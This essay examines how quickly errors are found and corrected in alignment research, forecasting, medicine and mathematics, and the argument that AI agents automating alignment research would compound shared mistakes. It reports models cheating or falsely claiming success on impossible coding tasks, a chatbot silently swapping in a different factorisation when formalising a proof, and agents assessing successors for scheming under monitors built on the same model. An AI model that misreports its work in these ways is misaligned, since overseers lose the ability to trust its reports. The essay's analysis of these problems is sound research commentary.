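The researchers most invested in an idea sometimes publish the evidence against it. *Sparse autoencoders* rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can understand. Sparse autoencoders became very popular after Anthropic published encouraging results in October 2023, and Google DeepMind released a large public collection of them in 2024.

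In March 2025 a DeepMind team reported in a forum post that sparse autoencoders had given disappointing results in a practical test. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training data. A simple probe trained directly on the model's activations did better than probes that used the autoencoders' features. The team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

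This correction came about 18 months after the first wave of enthusiasm, from the people responsible for one of the area's main resources. A disappointing result on some practical tasks doesn't make the features meaningless, and research on them continued. Google DeepMind itself released a new collection in December 2025. There was nothing to retract, but anyone choosing a tool for detecting harmful messages now had a good reason to try the simpler probe first.

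Alex Turner's case is more awkward because his theorems are correct. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which he and four colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2021, considers agents that maximise a reward perfectly in a simplified world. It proves that under certain conditions, for most possible rewards, the best strategy tends to keep the agent's options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. But others cited the paper as evidence about the AI systems companies actually train.

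Turner came to think that this was a mistake, since training a system with a reward doesn't generally produce one that maximises the reward. He wrote on LessWrong that he fantasised about retracting the paper, although he stood by a later one with more general theorems. Retraction would have been an odd remedy, because the proof was valid. The error was in the inference from ideal agents to trained ones, which other people often made in their own writing, much as the claim about β amyloid grew firmer with each citation. Turner could explain his view in new posts, but the conference version predates his change of mind and doesn't mention it.

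### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, along with a model that estimated when AI would surpass the best human programmers. In part of the model, METR's time horizon could grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

A blogger who writes as titotal published a detailed critique that June. One of the main objections was that the answer hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. Ten doublings take about 29 months and twenty take about 40, so an AI that needed twenty doublings instead of ten, because its time horizon was a thousand times shorter at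 the start, would reach the goal only about ten months later.

Publishing the code had not been enough to expose the problem. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader who had earlier experimented with the code recalled setting the probability of this kind of growth to nearly zero because it looked suspicious. The reader had not noticed how strange the curve was, or several other problems that titotal found.

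The exchange that followed was unusually civil. Titotal let the authors comment on the critique before publishing it, which Zvi Mowshowitz praised in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged some mistakes, paid titotal $500 and promised changes, but they didn't accept that the critique overturned their main conclusion, that AI might surpass the best programmers by 2027. They first replied that the criticism wouldn't move their central estimate much, but later edited the reply to concede that the resulting changes might.

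Lifland soon released an updated model, and at the end of 2025 the group published a new one that moved the forecast date for the full automation of programming about three years later. The group attributed much of that shift to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point, so titotal's criticism explains at most part of the change.

The critique appeared about eleven weeks after the scenario, and the scenario's authors gave a better response than most journals get. But the scenario had drawn a large public audience, and much of the discussion was about its dates. Many people who remembered those dates would never read a long technical argument on a forum, or the comments below it.

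### Fast criticism and slow correction

Critics published serious objections to CCS and *AI 2027* within months, the DeepMind team reported its own negative results, and Turner rejected a common use of his best-known paper. These cases don't support the charge that alignment researchers ignore their mistakes. *Science*, by contrast, took almost fifteen years to retract the paper on arsenic-based life.

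That comparison unfairly favors the forums, though, because it sets the time to a first criticism against the time to a formal retraction. Critics of the arsenic paper had published failed replications within two years, and the CCS paper has never had anything comparable to a retraction. Most people who use a flawed result may learn what is wrong with it no sooner in alignment research than in other fields, but nobody seems to have measured this.

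All four cases also involve prominent work, which attracts critics. Checking a forecasting model line by line takes many hours, and people are more willing to spend that time on widely discussed work. A mistake in an obscure post that three later papers depend on could easily survive, and it would not appear in a list of cases like these because nobody would have found it.

### New places for review

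Several projects now try to fill some of the gaps in alignment research. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports on an early attempt, linked to a conference of about 120 people in August and September 2024. The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months, although the organisers thought it should take two at most. They assigned reviews at random among the people who submitted papers, so many reviewed work outside their expertise.

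For the second issue, they offered reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. This cost about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors afterwards.

The same circle then founded the Alignment Journal, which plans to pay reviewers more, roughly $500 to $2,000 a review. One proposed scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that sum for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review is early and $300 for a public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

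Paying reviewers may help the Alignment Journal less than its organisers hope. In a trial at a medical journal, presented at the Peer Review Congress, 50% of the reviewers offered cash completed a review, compared with 42% of the others. Those offered cash took a median of 11 days instead of 12, and editors rated the two groups' reports equally good. The Alignment Journal would tie part of the payment to quality, which might lead to better reports, but editors would then have to judge quality fairly.

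The journal also intends to give reviewers a report from an AI checking service, at $30 to $50 a paper. Reviewers would probably see it only after writing their own reviews, so that they don't all start from the same list of problems. The journal is developing its own AI tools for other parts of the process.

The journal will keep a fixed version of record for each paper it publishes, so people will at least agree on what the paper claimed. Its editors say they want more negative results, including refutations of published work, but the scope they announced is narrower than that suggests. A paper's claim should still matter without any particular model or dataset, and the editors will normally reject a report of findings from inside a model unless it makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

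Farquhar's critique would probably qualify because it includes theorems. The DeepMind team's results on autoencoders might not, and titotal's critique of a forecast almost certainly wouldn't. One of the organisers wrote in the comments on *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* that they had no plans yet to support replications of experiments. The organiser also personally doubted that replication matters as much in machine learning as in the physical sciences. The conflicting scores and inflated gains in machine learning described earlier are a reason to disagree.

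The journal has moved more slowly than planned. Its organisers first hoped to take submissions from April 2026 at the earliest. By September, they had appointed editors, were inviting selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is too early to say whether the journal corrects mistakes better than the forums do.

The Unjournal is an older project that arranges public evaluations of research, mostly in economics and policy. In April 2026 its team was considering whether to take on more technical AI safety research (*Team Discussion*, 2026). It was also still deciding whether to evaluate a post on the limits of reinforcement learning that the philosopher Toby Ord had published in October 2025. People on another forum had already spent a week discussing the post.

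## Checking delay against building speed

The harm an uncorrected mistake does depends on both how long it stands and how fast new work builds on it. A week of discussion is a long time if people start building on a claim the same afternoon, but not if nobody uses it for a year.

A toy model shows how the two combine. The *building rate*, b, is the number of new dependent results that each existing result gains per year. The *verification latency*, T, is the time from a result's release until someone finds the error in it and the people who use it hear about it. The model assumes that every descendant of a flawed result gains dependents as fast as the original does. If N results rest on the flaw, counting the flawed result itself, they gain bN new ones a year between them. After a delay of T, the expected number is

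N = e^(bT).

The values below are invented for illustration.

| Building rate (per year) | Delay | bT | Results resting on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 years | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 3 months | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1 year | 6 | about 400 |

Faster building does not make each error more harmful as long as checking speeds up in proportion. The second field builds and checks twelve times as fast as the first. It makes more errors a year because it produces more results, but each error reaches no further than in the first field. The third field also builds twelve times as fast but checks only three times as fast, and each error reaches about ninety times as many results.

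Delay also does more harm in a fast field. At a building rate of 6, the number of affected results doubles with every six weeks an editor delays, whereas at a rate of 0.5 it grows by about 6% in six weeks.

The number of affected results varies widely around the average. When bT is 1.5, about 22% of flawed results (e^(−1.5)) have no dependents by the time someone catches them, while a few have many more than 4.5. Uneven delays raise the average. Suppose researchers in a field with a building rate of 0.5 catch half their errors after one year and the other half after five. The mean delay is still three years, but the average number of affected results rises from 4.5 to 6.9, because the errors caught late account for most of the affected results.

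### When use exposes the error

In the first model, the checking delay is fixed. But people who build on a result sometimes discover that it is wrong, and the more people build on it, the sooner this should happen.

Suppose that each affected result exposes the flaw at a rate of m per year. With N affected results, new dependents appear at a rate of bN and discovery comes at a rate of mN. The N cancels out, so the chance that the next event is a discovery is always m/(b + m), however far the error has spread. This is like rolling a die until a six comes up, and the expected number of affected results at discovery is

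1 + b/m.

With b = 6 and m = 2, that makes four. If everyone works twice as fast, b and m both double, so the answer is still four, and the discovery comes in half the time. In the first model, doubling the building rate while the delay stays at one year would raise the count from about 400 to about 160,000.

The rate m counts only the failures that somebody traces back to the earlier result and reports to others. If users run into trouble twice a year but trace and report it only one time in ten, m is 0.2 and the expected number is 31. With Chang's structure, some modellers worked around the trouble and some critics couldn't get their contrary results published.

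The second model suits errors that make later work fail visibly, such as the contamination in Hellinga's redesigned enzyme. Other errors leave later work looking normal. A meta-analysis counts a faked trial like any other trial, and the faulty loss formula in language-model training still produced models that worked. For such errors, m is close to zero and 1 + b/m is very large, so the first model fits better, and T depends on whether anyone has some other reason to check.

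### Growth levels off

No real field could have an error spreading exponentially for long, because it has only so many researchers and so many questions that a given result bears on. If at most K results could ever depend on the error, a standard formula for limited growth gives

N = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−bT)).

With K = 100, the first two rows of the table hardly change, from 4.5 to 4.3. The third drops from about 400 to 80, but 80 is four fifths of everything the error could reach.

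Papers also differ far more than they do in the model. Most gain few dependents or none, a handful gain thousands, and interest in nearly all of them fades. The total damage in a field therefore depends heavily on how quickly people check the few most widely used results.

### How long corrections take

Verification latency is the time taken to find an error plus the time taken to tell those who rely on it. Time to retraction is a rough measure of the first. *Citations After Retraction* (Hartley Belmar, 2025) gives a preliminary average of 2.5 years and a median of one year. The average is higher because some papers take much longer than most to be retracted. With a building rate of 0.5, an error caught after one year would have 1.6 results resting on it, and one caught after ten years would have 148.

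Papers that the public relies on seem to take longer to be retracted. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied citations to retracted papers in English Wikipedia and found a median time from publication to retraction of 1,926.5 days, more than five years. Part of the difference comes from the sample. A paper retracted within months has little time to be cited on Wikipedia first, so papers that lasted for years are overrepresented, but those are also the papers that other people have had time to build on.

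Shi and colleagues measured the second part of the delay directly, because Wikipedia keeps every version of every page. They found 1,181 citations to retracted papers, of which 845 needed repair because an editor had added them before the retraction, or afterwards without a warning in the text. Editors had fixed 83 of these before the journal retracted the paper. For the other 762, they measured the time from when the paper was both retracted and cited on the page until an editor removed the citation or added a warning to the text.

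| Field of the retracted paper | Citations | Median time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 days |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 days |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 days |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 days |
| All | 762 | 1,344 days |

When the study ended in October 2024, 278 of the citations were still uncorrected. The study did not count notices that appeared only in the reference list, where a program called RetractionBot puts its warnings, so a reader who checked the references may have learned of the retraction sooner. Editors tended to correct a citation faster once the bot had flagged it.

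Editors also acted faster when the paper had drawn attention on Twitter, and more slowly when it had many academic citations. The second finding implies that b and T can be high for the same papers, in which case combining an average delay with an average building rate would understate the damage. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative, though they can't confirm this from their data.

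In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek of the University of Michigan, who was not part of the team, noted that fewer than one in a thousand of the scientific papers cited on Wikipedia have been retracted. She thinks that the site "eventually gets it right". Shi replied that the proportion is low because retractions are rare everywhere. Readers of the affected pages still face the same delay.

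Even an easily confirmed error, such as a fabricated reference, may go uncorrected for a long time. Publishers had taken no action on nearly all the papers in Topaz's audit, so nobody can yet calculate a typical response time. They do act in some cases. Retraction Watch (2025) reported in November that Springer Nature had flagged a paper for citing a non-existent article attributed to one of Retraction Watch's founders, who was more likely than most readers to notice the error. The same week's news included a *Lancet* journal's retraction of a paper on Covid-19 and the drug metformin, nearly two years after the authors had asked for a correction.

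### Two errors from the pandemic

Covid-19 made medical research much faster and drew an exceptional number of people into checking it. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that claimed to collect hospital records from around the world. Three days later the World Health Organization announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial.

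Critics soon noticed that the study counted more Covid-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. Surgisphere would not give independent auditors its full data, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publishing it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere paper the same day, 34 days after publication.

In November 2020 a group led by Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt posted a preprint on ivermectin, a drug against parasites. It reported a very large reduction in deaths from Covid-19, and at least two meta-analyses that found a survival benefit included its data. The following summer Jack Lawrence, a student in London, noticed that parts of the text were plagiarised, and then got into the password-protected data file. He and others found that it contained duplicated patients and that most of the recorded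 deaths had happened before the trial's stated start. The preprint server withdrew the paper in July 2021, about eight months after it appeared.

One of the meta-analysis teams later excluded suspect and low-quality trials and no longer found a clear survival benefit. The other argued that a benefit remained without Elgazzar's data. Large trials in outpatients have since found no important benefit.

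At a building rate of 6, a delay of 13 days would leave about 1.2 results resting on an error, and a delay of eight months would leave about 55. These figures show how much the delay can matter when two errors appear in the same field at a similar pace, but they aren't estimates for the two papers. The Surgisphere study threatened trials that were already running, which gave many experts an immediate reason to examine it. The people who pooled Elgazzar's results had only his summary figures, which caused no trouble in the calculation. Lawrence found the problem by reading the paper closely.

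The model undercounts the harm from Surgisphere because it includes only research results. The World Health Organization interrupted its trial within three days of the study's publication, before another team could have written a paper using it, and resumed the trial on 3 June. Even a correction two weeks after publication was too late to prevent the interruption. The two papers are also famous scandals, so they are weak evidence of how quickly scientists corrected ordinary pandemic research.

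### Errors in mathematical proofs

Researchers can build on an error for years even in mathematics, which should be the easiest field to check because a proof contains everything a reader needs to test it. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described such an error in a paper he wrote in the early 1990s. The paper became part of the foundation of his field, and several groups studied it in seminars and used it in their own work. Around 1999 he lectured on the paper and found that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but a weaker and more complicated version was enough for the later results.

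In his other example, which took longer, he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem around 1990, and Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample in 1998. Simpson couldn't say where the proof went wrong, and Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013. He concluded that mathematicians rarely check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. In the model's terms, many people were using these results but m was close to zero, because a false lemma doesn't make the next proof break down.

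Voevodsky turned to *proof assistants*, programs that check proofs mechanically. In Lean, the most prominent today, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. The check is fast, but translating a proof into the formal language used to be extremely slow. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he wasn't fully sure of, and a team of volunteers finished it in July 2022.

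AI has greatly shortened that step. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The company said the model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 hours formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. If those figures are right, checking took about a fifth as long as building. If a whole field worked this way, checking would not limit how fast it could build.

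### What the Lean proof covers

A formal proof guarantees the formal theorem, but not the paper published alongside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof of this, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot silently used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

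Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest statement in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is a weaker claim, and its proof is different. Another estimate has a different formula and argument in the code. The researchers say that the code doesn't verify the paper, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

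The mismatch probably doesn't threaten the main theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters more for mathematicians who build on the work. They can rely on the Lean check if they use only the final theorem, but if they borrow the lemma with m + 4 derivatives, they are relying on a proof that no machine has checked, just as Voevodsky's readers relied on his lemma.

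Such mismatches may be quick to find. When the researchers asked a chatbot whether this lemma matched its Lean version, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes. But they had told it which lemma to look at, and checking a whole paper this way would require comparing every statement.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and that it was sharing Lean versions of many of the proofs.

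OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them a day later. A sign error in one manuscript invalidated an argument there and a construction that two other papers relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said he wasn't surprised that an error had spread across several manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

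The delay was one day, measured from release. But the two dependent papers already existed when OpenAI released the first paper. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated 18 September, so the error was probably at least 19 days old. When the same system writes a result and its sequels, measuring the delay from publication leaves out the time the system spent building on the result.

Accounts differ on who found the error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts and cites *Scientific American*. The difference matters because an internal audit could run before the next release, whereas outside experts can't check the papers until they are released.

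OpenAI's repository handles the second half of the delay better than most journals. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that corrections appear as new versions and the earlier ones stay public. Each withdrawn manuscript has a note explaining the gap in its argument.

About 42% of the release's main results have a Lean version, according to the repository. If each of the 372 families has one main result, roughly 216 still lack a formal check. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own specialty and told *New Scientist* that seven were of interest and only one had a formal check.

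For the rest, the delay depends on human readers, and the manuscripts are hard to follow. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Readers who can't follow a proof are unlikely to find a mistake in it. They may not build on it either, but an AI system could, and it can produce a follow-up in hours. Townsend thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, which would have delayed the release of the results that are slow to check.

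### A proof kept back for a month

OpenAI tried something closer to that with its next big claim. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

Holding back a manuscript stops outsiders from building on its details, but it also stops them from finding mistakes, and in this case the claim was already public. The committee released the Lean code in November. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the code proves less than OpenAI had suggested. The official description of the prize problem excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless they also establish certain properties of the theory,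 and the post says OpenAI's proof doesn't establish them. Lean can't settle that dispute, because it concerns whether the formal theorem is the one people wanted. The post also says that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanatory documents from it.

The committee released the manuscript later that month. The same hostile blogger wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that, in its assessments of the Yang–Mills proof, the committee mainly checked that the Lean code matches the claims in ordinary language. Bastounis and colleagues had found this comparison missing for Navier–Stokes. The blogger called the assessments of two further claims, about more realistic theories of particles, highly incomplete.

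## The argument that automated alignment research would compound mistakes

The physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills proof could compare OpenAI's claims with a formal theorem, but alignment researchers usually have nothing so definite. A study may show that a model answered honestly in a thousand test conversations, and someone then has to judge what this implies about untested conversations.

Some researchers argue that if AI agents take over alignment research, mistakes will spread further than they do among people. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument most fully. All four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They assume that the agents make honest mistakes rather than deliberately sabotaging the research.

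In the terms used for other fields, the argument has five premises:

1. Agents in an automated research pipeline build on one another's results at once, before any person has reviewed them.
2. Some of those results contain errors that reviewers miss.
3. The errors are correlated, because the agents share a model, training data and methods.
4. Alignment research has no safe way to learn from its failures.
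5. Checking does not speed up as much as building.

If all five hold, more results will depend directly or indirectly on an early mistake by the time anyone finds it than would in a field where humans do the research.

### Each model assesses the next

Bowkis and colleagues consider a particular plan, versions of which others have proposed. A company starts with an AI agent that it has good reason to trust. The agent and human researchers study the company's next, more capable agent and estimate the probability that it is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If that probability is low enough, the company puts the new agent to work, and the new agent helps assess its successor. People do a smaller share of the research each time. The hope is that each agent will be able to assess its successor if the successor is only slightly more capable.

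In an ordinary field, a false result misleads later researchers. Under this plan, it could also determine who the later researchers are, because an agent that people wrongly trust helps judge its successor. Each assessment therefore depends on the one before it. If five successive assessments are each 95% reliable, the chance that all five are right is only about 77%.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried one step of this on a small scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, but people still chose what to measure.

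### Work that is hard to mark

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has a result that experts can verify and agree on, such as a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear standard of success, although people may still judge it well. For example, nearly everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one.

The argument concerns *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, meaning the fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is "systematically flawed". Adding reviewers would help if they erred at random, but if they tend to err in the same direction, a larger panel will be more confident without being more accurate.

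Two such tasks are central to the plan: deciding what indirect measurements show, and combining many studies into a single estimate of risk. Researchers need indirect measurements, such as honesty tests and readings of a model's internal activations, because they can't release a possibly dangerous model to find out whether it does harm. Even without agents, people misjudged such measurements when they took the good test scores of contrast-consistent search as a sign that it had found what a model knows.

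Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' errors would be harder to spot than those of human researchers. Developers train agents to win human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes. Agents will also produce so many studies that people may overlook connections among them. Finally, research on systems far more capable than people may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

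The point about approval implies that better-looking work can be harder to check. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. Training the agent on the reviewers' verdicts then removes 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The agent now makes only 30 mistakes, but reviewers catch 10 of the 30, or a third, where they used to catch four fifths.

The same example shows a limit to the argument. Reviewers miss 20 mistakes, the same number as before, so the research that passes review is no worse. It gets worse if the agent also learns to present its mistakes more persuasively, or if reviewers see so few problems that they stop checking carefully.

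Models sometimes present failure as success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The false claims were easy to catch because the developers knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about an open research question.

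In a direct reply to Bowkis, Chen and colleagues object that much alignment research does have clear tests. They studied ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing benchmarks measure, including deception and *sycophancy*, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. They used benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than a reviewer's opinion, to judge whether an agent's remedy worked. For each kind, they also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

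This is a good answer for research of that type. But Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that benchmarks are only a proxy for how a model behaves in use. Someone still has to decide which behaviours to test and what a good score means. The audits of SWE-bench found that even tests that look objective can be wrong.

### When agents invent the measure

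People currently devise most of the measures that agents try to improve. One example is the *performance gap recovered*, which researchers use when a weak model supervises a stronger one. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a task, and the strong model would score 80% if trained on correct answers. If the strong model is instead trained on the weak model's answers and scores 75%, it has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or three quarters, of the gap.

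Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually propose their own measures. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that optimises against it. For example, a score for honesty might accidentally reward confident wording. Twenty groups of agents might each find a different way to raise the score, and all of them would be teaching models to sound confident. The twenty studies would share this error even if none of them cited another, because they all used the same score.

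Optimisation makes a flaw in a shared measure worse than an ordinary shared mistake, because an agent that tries hundreds of methods and keeps the highest-scoring one is quite likely to pick one that exploits the flaw. However, studies that use a named measure are easy to list once someone has found the problem, which is an advantage over a false claim that has spread through uncited reviews.

### Reuse before review

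Agents already build on each other's work quickly. In Chen's main experiments, five agents worked in parallel on the same problem and posted every result, with its code, to a shared forum where the others could extend it. A monitoring program approved the code before each run, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model. But the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and no person had to approve a result before another agent used it.

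People who are less worried can reply that agents can replicate studies quickly. Repeating a clinical trial may take years, whereas each method in Chen's experiments needed about half an hour of training on one processor. A pipeline could therefore require several repetitions before anyone used a result, which is impractical in most human fields. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that it looks good in the original experiment and two independent repetitions is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

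Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, dismisses replication of one AI's work by another as an "echo" if both share the same underlying architecture. That is too sweeping, because a fresh run with new data tests whether the first result was luck, whoever performs it. Easy replication therefore removes almost all errors due to chance, but it leaves shared errors such as a flawed measure, because the second agent will use the same measure and get the same wrong answer.

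### Ten favourable studies

Shared errors matter most when someone combines the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by agents, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong. The paper gives no numbers for this example, but invented ones show how large the effect can be.

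Suppose each study comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it isn't. A favourable result is then twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely if the model is safe. Someone who began with even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.1%.

Now add a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw which makes all ten favourable regardless. The ratio becomes

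(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.197 / 0.100 ≈ 2.

The chance that the model is unsafe is now about one in three. The ten studies together provide hardly more evidence than one of them alone. The error comes from treating the studies as independent, and it can occur even if every study's findings are reported accurately.

| Favourable studies, with no unfavourable ones | Evidence for safety if independent | Evidence for safety with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
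|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

In the last column, the evidence is strongest after four studies and then weakens. Even a safe model should fail about two studies in ten, so a long unbroken run of good results increasingly suggests that something is wrong with the studies. Eight favourable results out of ten would be better evidence of safety, at about 28 to 1, because this particular flaw would have made all ten favourable.

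A real flaw would seldom be so complete, and nobody knows whether 10% is a reasonable figure. But the result doesn't depend on a high figure. With a 1% chance of a shared flaw, ten favourable studies give odds of about 12 to 1. To get back to about 100 to 1, we would have to be 99.9% sure that the studies had no such flaw.

### People share blind spots too

The arithmetic would be the same if people had written the ten papers. The history of other fields doesn't support Jeannot's claim that errors in human pipelines, unlike those in AI pipelines, are "largely uncorrelated". The many small studies of candidate genes for depression, for instance, had much the same weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

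So the argument needs the narrower claim that agents' errors are *more* correlated than people's. This is very likely true of many copies of one model, which have identical weights. Human fields also have outsiders. Biochemists doubted Chang's structures because they had learned about the protein in a different way, and geneticists with much larger samples exposed the problem with candidate genes. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be a model from another company.

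Different models disagree, but less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on one leaderboard with 71 models, against 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

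Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, like those in FrontierMath, because models that give the right answer to a faulty question are all marked wrong. That would affect the most accurate models most, since they make few real mistakes and faulty questions would form a larger share of their apparent errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions faulty questions as one possible explanation for a similar pattern, in which GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence to a set of 46 difficult science questions. The sample was small, and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant.

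Correlated errors weaken any check that relies on agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a test question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would have been right about 98% of the time.

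Voting may be the wrong way to use several models, though. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine tenths of those the majority got wrong. A person who looked into every disagreement would have had a chance to catch most of the majority's mistakes, but would also have had to investigate many cases where the majority was right. Similarly, in Litvak's experiment with planted errors in psychology papers, several AI systems together found many more of the errors than the best one did alone. Different models can usefully check each other when a model that disagrees identifies something a person can confirm. It is much easier to confirm that a control group is missing than to confirm a judgement about what ten studies imply.

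Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. An older agent assessing a better one could therefore reject a correction as well as accept a mistake.

### Learning from failure

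Most fields can recover from a period of poor judgement because later evidence eventually exposes their mistakes. Physicists gave up the aether after new experiments and a better theory, and they lost little by having believed in it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on being corrected in time. If an assessment is too optimistic, a company may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

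A commenter on a forum copy of the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts alignment research with *capabilities research*, which aims to make AI more powerful. The commenter says people can judge capabilities research by things like revenue and try again if an attempt fails, but judging alignment depends on human opinion, which may be faulty.

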